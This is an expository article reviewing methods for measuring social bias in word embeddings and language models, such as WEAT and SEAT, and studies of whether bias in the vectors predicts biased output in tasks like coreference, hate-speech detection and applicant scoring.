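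To test significance, the researcher pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and computes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as that of the original grouping.

In an invented two-dimensional example, let "salary" be (1, 0) and "wedding" (0, 1). The men's names are Jack (0.8, 0.6) and Paul (0.96, 0.28), and the women's names are Emma (0.6, 0.8) and Amy (0.28, 0.96). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosines are just dot products. Jack's score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and Paul's is 0.68, while Emma's is −0.2 and Amy's is −0.68. The test statistic is 0.88 − (−0.88) = 1.76. The two means differ by 0.88 and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so d is also 1.76. There are only six ways to split four names into two pairs, and the real split gives the largest difference, so p is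 1/6. That is the lowest p possible with four names, and it is too high to be significant. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 splits, so p can be much smaller.

The effect size can't exceed 2, a value it reaches when every name in X has one score and every name in Y has another. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.76. A large effect size therefore means that the groups barely overlap, but the gap between them can still be tiny. d would also stay the same if all four scores rose by 0.7, because it depends only on differences between scores. Both women would then be closer to "salary" than to "wedding", but the test would still show an association between women and family.

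Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, with word lists from published IAT studies. They found the human association in every case they tried:

| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
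| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's, women's names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts words | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts words | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The p-values ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 0.018. The effect sizes for people and for GloVe are not on a common scale, because the standard deviation reflects differences between people in an IAT and differences between words in WEAT. The test with the smallest effect in people had the largest effect in GloVe.

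"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" also tests a word embedding on names from a field experiment. In that experiment, researchers sent employers nearly 5,000 CVs and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In the embedding, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, with an effect size of 1.50 for one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 for another. This is evidence that the two groups of names carry different associations in text. It isn't evidence about automated hiring, because nobody used the embedding to choose applicants.

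A variant of the test gives each word its own score, which researchers can compare with real-world data. For 50 occupation words, female association had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of those occupations in the United States in 2015. For 50 names that both men and women use, its correlation with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. The occupation words are a somewhat rough match for the employment categories, because embeddings have no vectors for phrases. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) report in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations that had no suitable single word.

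### Sentences, images and hidden states

A contextual model's vector for "Emma" depends on the surrounding words, so the test needs a context. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into a plain template to make sentences such as "This is Katie" or "There is love", then runs WEAT on the sentence vectors. They got each sentence vector by averaging the token vectors for some models and by taking the vector at a single position for others.

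Sentences can also express things that single words can't. In one test, the target sentences described a named woman or man as "an engineer with superior technical skills", and the attribute sentences called the engineer likable. The test drew on a finding in psychology that people like women less than men when the women clearly succeed in a typically male job. May and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in any of the seven models after correcting for the number of tests.

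Older sentence encoders mostly gave the same results as word embeddings, but newer ones did not. On the sentence version of the career and family test, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors, but 0.35 for GPT, 0.08 for BERT and −0.38 for ELMo, three early contextual models. Other results suggest that the test was failing, so these lower values may not mean that the newer models were less biased. BERT's sentence vectors strongly linked maths with men and arts with women (p = 10⁻⁵), but gave no significant result when science words replaced the maths words (p = 0.14). GPT showed the reverse, with p-values of 0.89 for maths and 10⁻⁴ for science. On three versions of the test for European American and African American names, ELMo had p-values of 1, 0.97 and 10⁻⁴. The only significant result came from the version with the shortest lists, which should have been the least sensitive.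 May and colleagues concluded that the lists did not represent coherent concepts to these models, and that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent.

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced the words with pictures and computed the same statistic. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) reproduced eight documented human biases, on topics ranging from insects and flowers to race and gender. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the 15 tests use about 200 images in total, drawn from IAT materials, a standard image dataset and Google Image Search. Unlike the word "woman", a photograph of a woman also shows clothes, a background and a pose, any of which may affect the cosine. The result also depends on which layer supplies the vectors, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social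 Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that the best layer differs between models and training methods.

A recent measure compares a language model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can stretch the space, so Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, describe each sentence by its position relative to others. They average a sentence's activations in the final layer, compute the cosine with each of 1,000 neutral "anchor" sentences, and treat the list of 1,000 cosines as the sentence's new vector. A group's score B is its average distance from negative sentences ("This person is unreliable") minus its average distance from positive ones ("This person is trustworthy"). The measure is the change

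ΔB = B(after) − B(before).

Suppose the sentences about a group are at distance 2.0 from the positive sentences and 2.1 from the negative ones, so B is 0.1. If fine-tuning changes the distances to 2.2 and 2.0, B becomes −0.2 and ΔB is −0.3, which means the sentences about the group have moved towards the negative ones.

The new vectors still consist of cosines, so ΔB can change while the outputs stay the same. Jeliński and colleagues call ΔB a proxy and defend it empirically. It was stable when they changed the anchors or the attribute sentences, and it correlated with changes in biased output in 15 of 18 settings.

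### How the choice of words can decide the result

All these tests depend on hand-written word lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their ten word pairs differed in how accurately they classified words by gender. They asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, then checked which member of each pair every word was closer to. "She" and "he" classified 92% of these words correctly, but "Mary" and "John" only 75%. For stereotypical words, such as "sewing" and "football", "she" and "he" classified 89% correctly, and "female" and "male" 75%. Both "female" and "male" lay on the female side of the gender direction, perhaps because writers tend to use "male" in phrases like "male nurse".

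Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, summarise two studies of how word choice affects bias scores. Zhang and colleagues found that using a different gender pair, or merely capitalising a word, could change the size and even the direction of a score. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 gender pairs from earlier papers and also found that the choice of pair could make a large difference. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds that the word lists are usually short and that many studies have no control words. Without control words, a reader can't tell whether "nurse" is any closer to "she" than a random noun would be.

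In 2019 Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved, in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, that WEAT has flaws that make it overestimate associations, so a researcher can produce a finding of bias by choosing suitable words. With one target word on each side, for example, the standard deviation of the two scores is exactly half the gap between them, so the effect size is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal. Suppose "table" is closer to "he" than to "she" by 0.011, and "chair" by 0.010. WEAT then gives "table" the largest possible male association relative to "chair". If "chair" has the larger difference when the test uses "him" and "her" instead, the effect size becomes −2. The p-value would reveal the problem, since it can't fall below 0.5 with two target words. With longer lists, however, a researcher can try different words until the result is significant.

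Their alternative is the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the dot product

RIPA(w) = w · b,

where b is a vector of length 1 along the first principal component of the differences between paired words. With "she" and "he" as the only pair, b is the gender direction d from the earlier two-dimensional example, so "nurse" at (4, 3) has a RIPA of 4. No standard deviation appears in the formula, so a tiny association stays tiny.

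One drawback of RIPA is that it grows with the length of the word's vector, so a "nurse" at (8, 6) would score 8 although none of its cosines would change. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that RIPA also needs attribute words that come in pairs, such as "she" and "he". "Friend" and "poison" are not an obvious pair, which makes RIPA hard to use for the tests of pleasantness.

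### Do the scores repeat?

Reliability is how consistent a measure stays when conditions that shouldn't matter change. Du and colleagues tested the reliability of gender bias scores using word2vec and GloVe embeddings trained on two Reddit forums and on Wikipedia articles. For each combination of algorithm and corpus, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting vectors and other random parts of training. They scored thousands of words against 23 gender pairs using three rules: the difference between a word's cosine similarities to the two words in a pair, RIPA, and a count of how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female.

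Most scores were at least moderately consistent when the embeddings were retrained with different random seeds. Du and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every seed gives the same scores and close to 0 if the differences between scores are all noise. Values between 0.5 and 0.75 conventionally count as moderate, and most words and gender pairs scored above 0.6, whichever rule they used. With word2vec on Wikipedia, 0.01% of the 10,000 most common English words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Scores were less reliable for rare words than for common ones, and for plural pairs such as "boys" and "girls" than for their singular forms.

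The three rules agreed poorly, with a low intraclass correlation for most words and pairs in every corpus. Ordinary correlations between the rules' scores for target words were much higher, at 0.92 for cosine differences and RIPA, 0.90 for cosine differences and neighbour counts, and 0.84 for RIPA and neighbour counts. Ordinary correlation ignores differences in scale, but intraclass correlation counts them as disagreement, so two rules can rank words in nearly the same order and still have a low intraclass correlation. The embedding method accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed on a word, and the choice of corpus for only 3%.

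Du and colleagues also checked whether the words in a list belong together, using Cronbach's alpha. For a list of t words it is

α = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total),

where the variances describe how the scores change from one gender pair to another. Most lists reached 0.7, the usual threshold. The list of maths words did well on a science forum but poorly on a history forum, where the result also varied a lot between methods. The threshold is not very demanding for a list of eight words, the length of the lists in this part of the study. If all eight have equal variances and each pair of words has a correlation of only 0.25, alpha is already 0.73.

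### Word frequency

Retraining an embedding on the same text can't reveal an error that recurs every time, such as one caused by word frequency. In the idealised theory of word2vec, the overall frequency of the pronouns cancels out of an occupation's position along "he minus she". Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found that pronoun frequency still affects the cosines of trained embeddings.

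Researchers shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia into random order, which destroys every association but leaves each word as common as before. Common words still had high cosines with one another in word2vec, GloVe and FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words. If cosines reflected only shared contexts, the average cosine of randomly chosen pairs of words should have been about the same at every frequency, but it depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of settings that the researchers tried.

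To test how word frequency affects bias scores, Valentini and colleagues randomly deleted sentences containing "he" from the real text. This cut its occurrences from about 12 million to as few as 10,000, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Random deletion leaves the mix of words around "he" roughly unchanged, so a word's gender association should stay the same. In the GloVe embeddings, however, common words drifted towards "she" and rare words towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". In FastText, every frequency group had a female bias on average. The researchers found similar shifts for "African" and "European" and for "rich" and "poor".

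WEAT is partly protected from such shifts because it compares two sets of target words, and any shift that affects both equally cancels out. But the shifts in GloVe depended on how common the target word was. Caliskan and colleagues left out some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus. If the remaining names were still rarer than the European American ones, frequency could account for part of the effect size of 1.41.

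### When all the vectors point the same way

A further problem is that cosines are inflated in contextual models. Ethayarajh found in 2019 that the activations of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 are anisotropic, meaning they occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, so even unrelated words have a high cosine.

Adding a third coordinate of 3 to every vector in the WEAT example shows the effect. "Salary" becomes (1, 0, 3) and "wedding" becomes (0, 1, 3), so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9. Jack's cosine with "salary" rises from 0.8 to 0.98 and his cosine with "wedding" from 0.6 to 0.96, so his score falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The other scores and their standard deviation also shrink tenfold, so the effect size stays at 1.76 and does not reflect how small the differences have become.

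Differences this small are easy to disturb. If Emma's third coordinate is 1 instead of 3, her score changes from −0.02 to −0.045, even though her first two coordinates, which relate to career and family, stay the same. In a real model, the shared component may vary with grammar or word frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that much of the visible geometry reflects syntax and frequency instead of meaning. This could help explain SEAT's erratic results, since a small change in a template might change the cosines more than a different name does.

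Subtracting the average cosine between random words is a common correction that makes an individual cosine easier to interpret. But it has no effect on WEAT, because each score is the difference between two average cosines, so the subtracted number cancels. In the invented example, subtracting the shared vector (0, 0, 3) before computing the cosines would restore the original scores.

The cone is not necessarily a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite work in which more evenly spread vectors fit poorly with clustering and classification, and other work that traces the cone to the attention mechanism. Adding a constant vector to every activation also need not change the output, because the next layer can cancel its effect with another constant.

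### How noise shrinks a correlation

Researchers who want to know whether bias scores predict behaviour usually correlate the scores with some measure of biased output. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

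Reliability here is the share of the variance in a measure that comes from real differences. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the bias score has a reliability of 0.5 and the output measure 0.7, this factor is 0.59. A perfect correlation would then appear as 0.59, and a true correlation of 0.6 as about 0.35. In the second case, a researcher might call the relationship weak when it is fairly strong.

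With the same reliabilities, measurement noise would not reduce a strong correlation to almost nothing. By the formula, an observed correlation of 0.05 implies a true one of only 0.08, although in a small study chance could still have hidden a larger one.

Reliability depends on how much the true scores of the objects being compared differ, so a study needs the reliability for its own objects. Suppose retraining shifts bias scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true scores of different words have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. If a study instead compares embeddings whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same noise gives a reliability of 0.5. Du and colleagues' figures are for individual words and gender pairs, so they don't automatically apply to a study that compares whole models. They also suggest testing the reliability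 of output measures, which their study did not cover.

### What the scores are valid for

A score can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what its users claim it measures. When Valentini and colleagues shuffled Wikipedia four more times, they saw the same pattern, so the cosines were consistent, but the shuffled text contained no associations to measure. An error of this kind can raise a correlation as well as lower it, for example if word frequency affects both the bias score and the model's output, so the formula for random noise doesn't apply.

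There is reasonable evidence that association tests are valid for text. Besides matching employment figures, the scores reflect associations that simple counts miss. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected. A count of such phrases would make nursing look male, but the embedding places "nurse" nearer to "female" because it draws on all the contexts in which the words occur.

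Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as an indicator that embeddings reproduce human associations, and that researchers only later used it to predict bias. One can therefore defend using the tests to study a corpus, as a historian might to learn how writers described women, even if the tests predict a system's behaviour badly. Social scientists have, for example, applied them to books from each decade between 1800 and 2000 and found that gender associations weakened over time but did not disappear.

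The work on frequency is also a problem for this defence. If "she" becomes more common relative to "he" over two centuries, that alone could produce some of the apparent change in gender bias. Researchers can check by shuffling each decade's text, training on the shuffled text and seeing how much of the trend remains. They can also average over several seeds to reduce noise, whereas a developer typically deploys a single embedding with whatever noise it contains.

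For some systems, an association test also predicts behaviour. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program that rates the tone of a text by adding up how close each word is to positive and negative words. It would rate a film review higher with a European American actor's name in it than with an African American one, because the name's closeness to those words is part of the rating.

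## Correlation studies: does bias in the embeddings predict biased output?

Most systems pass embeddings to a trained model, so the associations in the vectors may not reach the output. The simplest way to check is a correlation study, in which researchers score a set of embeddings or models for bias in the vectors (intrinsic bias) and bias in the output (extrinsic bias), then see whether the two scores rise and fall together.

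For several years, hardly anyone tested whether bias in embeddings predicts biased output. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of papers on bias in language technology were about word embeddings. Many researchers tried to remove bias from embeddings, assuming this would make the systems built on them fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed that assumption.

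### Making embeddings more and less biased

A single embedding provides only one data point, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues created more by raising or lowering the bias in their embeddings. One method changed the training text. They deleted some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce gender bias, or some that went against one, such as "She was a talented analyst", to increase it. They always removed less than 5% of the text. The other method, Attract-Repel, moves the vectors after training. They used it to move "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to reduce bias, and did the reverse to increase it.

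The researchers applied both methods to word2vec and fastText embeddings. For each version of the embeddings, they computed WEAT effect sizes, then trained a new model with the vectors held fixed and measured its bias on a task. In total, they trained hundreds of models.

One task was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", along with versions that swap the pronoun. The bias score is how much better the system does when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the occupation. The other task was detecting hate speech in tweets. In English, the researchers compared tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women, and in Spanish they looked at tweets aimed at women and at migrants. They measured gaps in precision (the share of flagged tweets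 that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged).

For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the output gap when the embeddings were word2vec, but no significant correlation when they were fastText. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that this is because fastText also uses parts of words, so changing one word affects others that share those parts.

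For English hate speech, the pooled data showed no relationship, but within each group of embeddings bias did correlate with recall, moderately positively for those altered with Attract-Repel and moderately negatively for those trained on altered text. Before any alteration, the direction of the bias also depended on the embedding method. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

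In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any condition, and migrant bias showed one only in a narrow condition, where the researchers thought it was probably noise. They had to write new word lists for these tests because nearly all the science and arts nouns in the existing Spanish version of WEAT were grammatically feminine, which affects cosines regardless of any stereotype.

Despite the paper's title, the measures did sometimes correlate, but no correlation held across all tasks, languages and embedding methods. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test applications directly, and expected the relationship to be even less clear in more complex models.

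### Nineteen contextual models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 existing contextual models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, without altering their bias. Only one of their intrinsic measures, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), concerns geometry. It adapts WEAT to the vectors that a model computes for words in natural sentences. The other two measures used the probabilities that the models gave to words or sentences.

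The extrinsic measures covered toxic comment detection, hate speech detection, and the toxicity and sentiment of text the models generated. For each measure, Cao and colleagues computed a score for every group, such as each racial group, and took the variance of these scores as the model's bias. They then correlated the variances across models.

CEAT was compared with four output measures for each of gender, race and religion. The twelve correlations ranged from −0.42 to 0.67, and half were negative. A probability-based measure was not consistently better, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.73. StereoSet, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to their opposites, had no significant correlation with stereotyping in generated text.

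The design would have made a real link hard to find. Only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text, and with 12 data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The variance also ignores which group a model disfavours. If CEAT shows a bias against one group and the generated text shows an equally large bias against another, the two variances match. The output scores also depended on settings such as sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1, the share of sentences that a classifier rated as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

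### How much the fine-tuning data explains

A correlation can also arise because the embeddings and the output reflect the same society. Suppose most nurses are women both in the web text that a language model learns from and in the biographies that a developer later uses to fine-tune it. The model will associate nurses with women both before and after fine-tuning, even if the first association did not cause the second.

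In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these influences. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They based their intrinsic scores on RoBERTa's probabilities, such as how much more likely it rated "she" than "he" in sentences about nurses. They therefore correlated one kind of output with another, but shared causes are equally a problem for scores computed from vectors.

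Before any intervention, the intrinsic and extrinsic scores had a correlation of 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". For the biographies, Steed and colleagues then fitted the regression

log (TPR for "she" / TPR for "he") = β₁ × intrinsic score + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + controls,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. Reducing the intrinsic score by 0.3, about as much as a debiasing method achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a change of 6.5%. In the toxicity task, the intrinsic score mattered more but still less than the data. An increase of one standard deviation in RoBERTa's negative associations with a term went with a 3.7% higher rate of false alarms, and a 10% increase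 in toxic mentions of the term went with a 6.3% higher rate.

Versions of the model trained only on the biographies, starting from random weights, had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pre-trained model (r = 0.93). The fine-tuning data was therefore enough to produce most of that pattern.

Pre-training still matters. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of the identity terms from the toxicity data, the pre-trained model kept nearly the same biases (r = 0.93), but the biases of a model without pre-training were almost uncorrelated with the original ones (r = 0.09). The pre-trained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. It had evidently learned something about the word during pre-training, perhaps from its use as an insult on the web.

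The share of "she" biographies predicted the bias well, but balancing the biographies within each occupation barely changed the bias, so the regression doesn't identify the exact cause either. The share is probably a proxy for other features of the biographies, such as differences in how people describe men and women.

### How easily a probe extracts gender

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reversed the usual procedure by editing the fine-tuning data to make a model's output less biased, then looking at how its vectors had changed. For the biographies, they removed names and gendered words or balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation. For coreference, they removed names or added copies of sentences with the genders swapped. They used RoBERTa for both tasks and repeated each training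 run with many random seeds.

They compared CEAT with compression, a measure of how easily a probe can extract gender from the vectors. The probe trains on a small part of the data and predicts the rest, then trains on a larger part, and so on. If gender is easy to extract, the probe soon predicts it well, so recording the correct labels takes few bits beyond the probe's predictions, and compression is high.

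In coreference, compression explained 82% of the variance in the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (a correlation of 0.91), and CEAT explained 25% (a correlation of 0.50). For the biographies, compression explained between 0.1% and 35% of the variance, depending on the output measure, and CEAT explained at most 8%.

Much of the correlation behind the 82% figure may reflect a single contrast between two clusters of coreference models. Models trained without gender-swapped sentences had an average compression of about 2.0 and an output gap of about 7 points, while those trained with them had an average compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points.

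Compression was also better matched to the task than CEAT was. In coreference, the probe predicted whether an occupation was stereotypically male or female from WinoBias sentences with the pronoun hidden, so it measured how well the vectors encoded a stereotype in the same sentences used to measure the output. For the biographies, the probe predicted group membership, namely the gender of the person described, and the correlations were much weaker.

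A retraining experiment helps explain the weak correlation for biographies. One output score was the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the classifier's accuracy gap between women and men. When Orgad and colleagues balanced the data by discarding some biographies, this score fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. They then retrained only the last layer on the original, unbalanced data, with the rest of the network frozen, and the score rose to 0.70. The vectors had still contained gender in a usable form, but the last layer had stopped using it.

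When they instead removed names and gendered words, compression fell much further, to 1.70. Yet the output score was 0.70 before they retrained the last layer and 0.71 afterwards, almost the same as for the balanced model after retraining. In this comparison, compression indicated how much bias retraining the last layer could bring back, but not how biased the final classifier would be.

### Were the two scores about the same bias?

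The WEAT lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used measure whether words for women are closer to "family" than to "career", or to "poetry" than to "algebra". WinoBias tests whether a system links "physician" more readily to "he" than to "she". An embedding's gender associations with family or poetry can change without its associations with occupations changing, so a weak correlation between the two scores may show only that they measure different biases.

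Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the study with word lists matched to each task. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful or harmless tweets, and in tweets about or by the groups they compared. They also added a comparison between tweets in white and African American English. They generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, which gave them more than twice as many data points as the original study.

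The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the two.

| Output test | Embedding | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | word2vec | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, gender | fastText | −0.22 to −0.08 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
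| Hate speech, gender | fastText | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | fastText | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

Matching the lists raised the correlation in coreference from almost none to very strong. Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings themselves, and when they moved occupations closer to "he" or "she", the way the system resolved pronouns changed predictably. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of ready-made models would be.

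However, the comparison changes two things at once, because Katô and Miyao matched both the word lists they used to alter the embeddings and those they used to measure bias. With the original lists, they altered the positions of career, science and arts words, which may have moved the WinoBias occupations very little. The output gap might then have varied too little for any intrinsic measure to predict it. Their word2vec results with the original lists also differ from the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found, so the outcome seems sensitive to other details of the method.

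Even a strong correlation does not make WEAT a substitute for testing the output. Embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 still led to a gap of about 0.1 in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

Matching the lists had much less effect on the results for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because the task depends less directly on individual words. In WinoBias, the system has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the classifier has to consider the rest of the tweet.

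The hate-speech results still do not look quite like pure noise, and are compatible with a small real effect. If African American English lies closer to hateful words, a classifier should flag more of the tweets written in it. It would catch more of the hateful ones but also raise more false alarms, so recall would rise and precision would fall. Katô and Miyao used this reasoning to derive the expected signs of the precision and recall correlations. With matched lists, all eight correlations have the expected sign, although most are not significant, and precision and recall are not independent.

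Cao and colleagues had already found signs of the same problem in contextual models. When they replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of its nine correlations with toxicity measures increased and the other stayed the same. The correlation for gender and toxic generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but many of the others were still too weak to be significant.

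### The same measure on both sides

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) avoided the mismatch by using the same measure for both scores. They tested four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias sentences, where the task is to decide which of two occupations a pronoun refers to. They measured an occupation's bias as the difference between how often a model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one. The intrinsic score used the model's next-token predictions without a task prompt, and the extrinsic score used its answers to a multiple-choice prompt, with or without worked examples.

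Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two scores was at least 0.94 in every model. In a question-answering test, it was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that bias carries over from a model to its prompted use, and warn against reading the earlier studies as evidence that bias in pre-trained models is harmless.

These correlations show that a model's bias stays consistent when the wording of the task changes. They don't show that geometry predicts behaviour, because both scores come from the model's outputs. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. The correlations also compare occupations within a model, whereas Cao and colleagues compared whole models, and a high correlation across occupations doesn't guarantee one across models. Llama 3 8B had a higher average intrinsic bias than Falcon 40B (36.9% against 29.5%),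 but its bias was slightly lower when prompted without examples (27.8% against 28.2%).

A correlation also ignores the size of a bias if the pattern stays the same. Llama 3 8B's average bias fell to 15.1% when the prompt included 100 anti-stereotypical examples, chosen mostly from the occupations for which the model was most biased, but the correlation with its intrinsic scores was still 0.91. The pattern itself changed when each prompt began with a statement that reversed the stereotypes for its two occupations, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation then became −0.62. The model's weights were the same throughout, so training alone did not determine the pattern of bias.

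### Surnames, status and decisions

Outside researchers usually can't see the vectors inside commercial models, so many now measure associations by prompting. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella treat models' answers as a proxy for their internal representations in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025). They cite work by Bai and colleagues in which prompted associations predicted real-world bias better than measures based on a model's internals.

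*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested whether such associations predict decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly linked to social class in Santiago. Ten were elite, ten were common, and ten were rare, included to check that a model wasn't simply reacting to unusual names. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, each answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses.

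To measure associations, Abdullah X asked each model to spread 100 probability points over levels of university prestige or types of school, given only a surname. To measure decisions, the study had the models score fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with both an elite and a common surname, while the evidence about the applicant stayed the same. The study calls the difference between the two scores decision leakage.

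Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and all eight gave elite surnames more points than rare ones. But the surnames hardly changed the models' decisions. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, a difference of 62 points, but its decision scores differed by an average of only 0.01 points, in favour of the common surnames. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, and the largest decision effect relative to the spread of its scores, though that effect was still under a tenth of a standard deviation.

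A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small, so Abdullah X also ran equivalence tests. These check whether the data rule out an effect larger than a set margin in either direction, here 0.10 standard deviations. Five models passed. The two GPT models in the study, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, failed because their estimates were too imprecise, and Llama 4 Maverick was close to the margin.

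The correlation between association and decision leakage was 0.201 across the eight models (p = 0.633) and 0.065 across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames (p = 0.565). The eight-model estimate is very imprecise because it rests on so few data points. By the standard formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Leaving out GPT-5.4 Nano, whose decision effect is the least precise, changes the correlation from 0.20 to −0.13.

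The near-zero decision effects are therefore more informative than the correlation. In at least five models, a surname had almost no effect on the score, even though most of these models could readily identify which surnames sounded upper-class. This is good evidence that a prompted association need not affect a decision. But the study measured associations through prompts rather than vectors, so it doesn't test whether the models' geometry predicts their decisions. The decision prompts also supplied four kinds of relevant evidence and, in the main test, explicit weights for them, which left little room for a surname to affect the score. Without the weights, no advantage for elite surnames remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but a recruiter's real prompt might be much vaguer.

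### What a weak correlation can mean

The measures may be too noisy to reveal a real link. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that many intrinsic measures for contextual models are incompatible with one another, and that their results change with the sentence template and the choice of embedding. If two measures rank the same models differently, they can't both predict bias in the output well.

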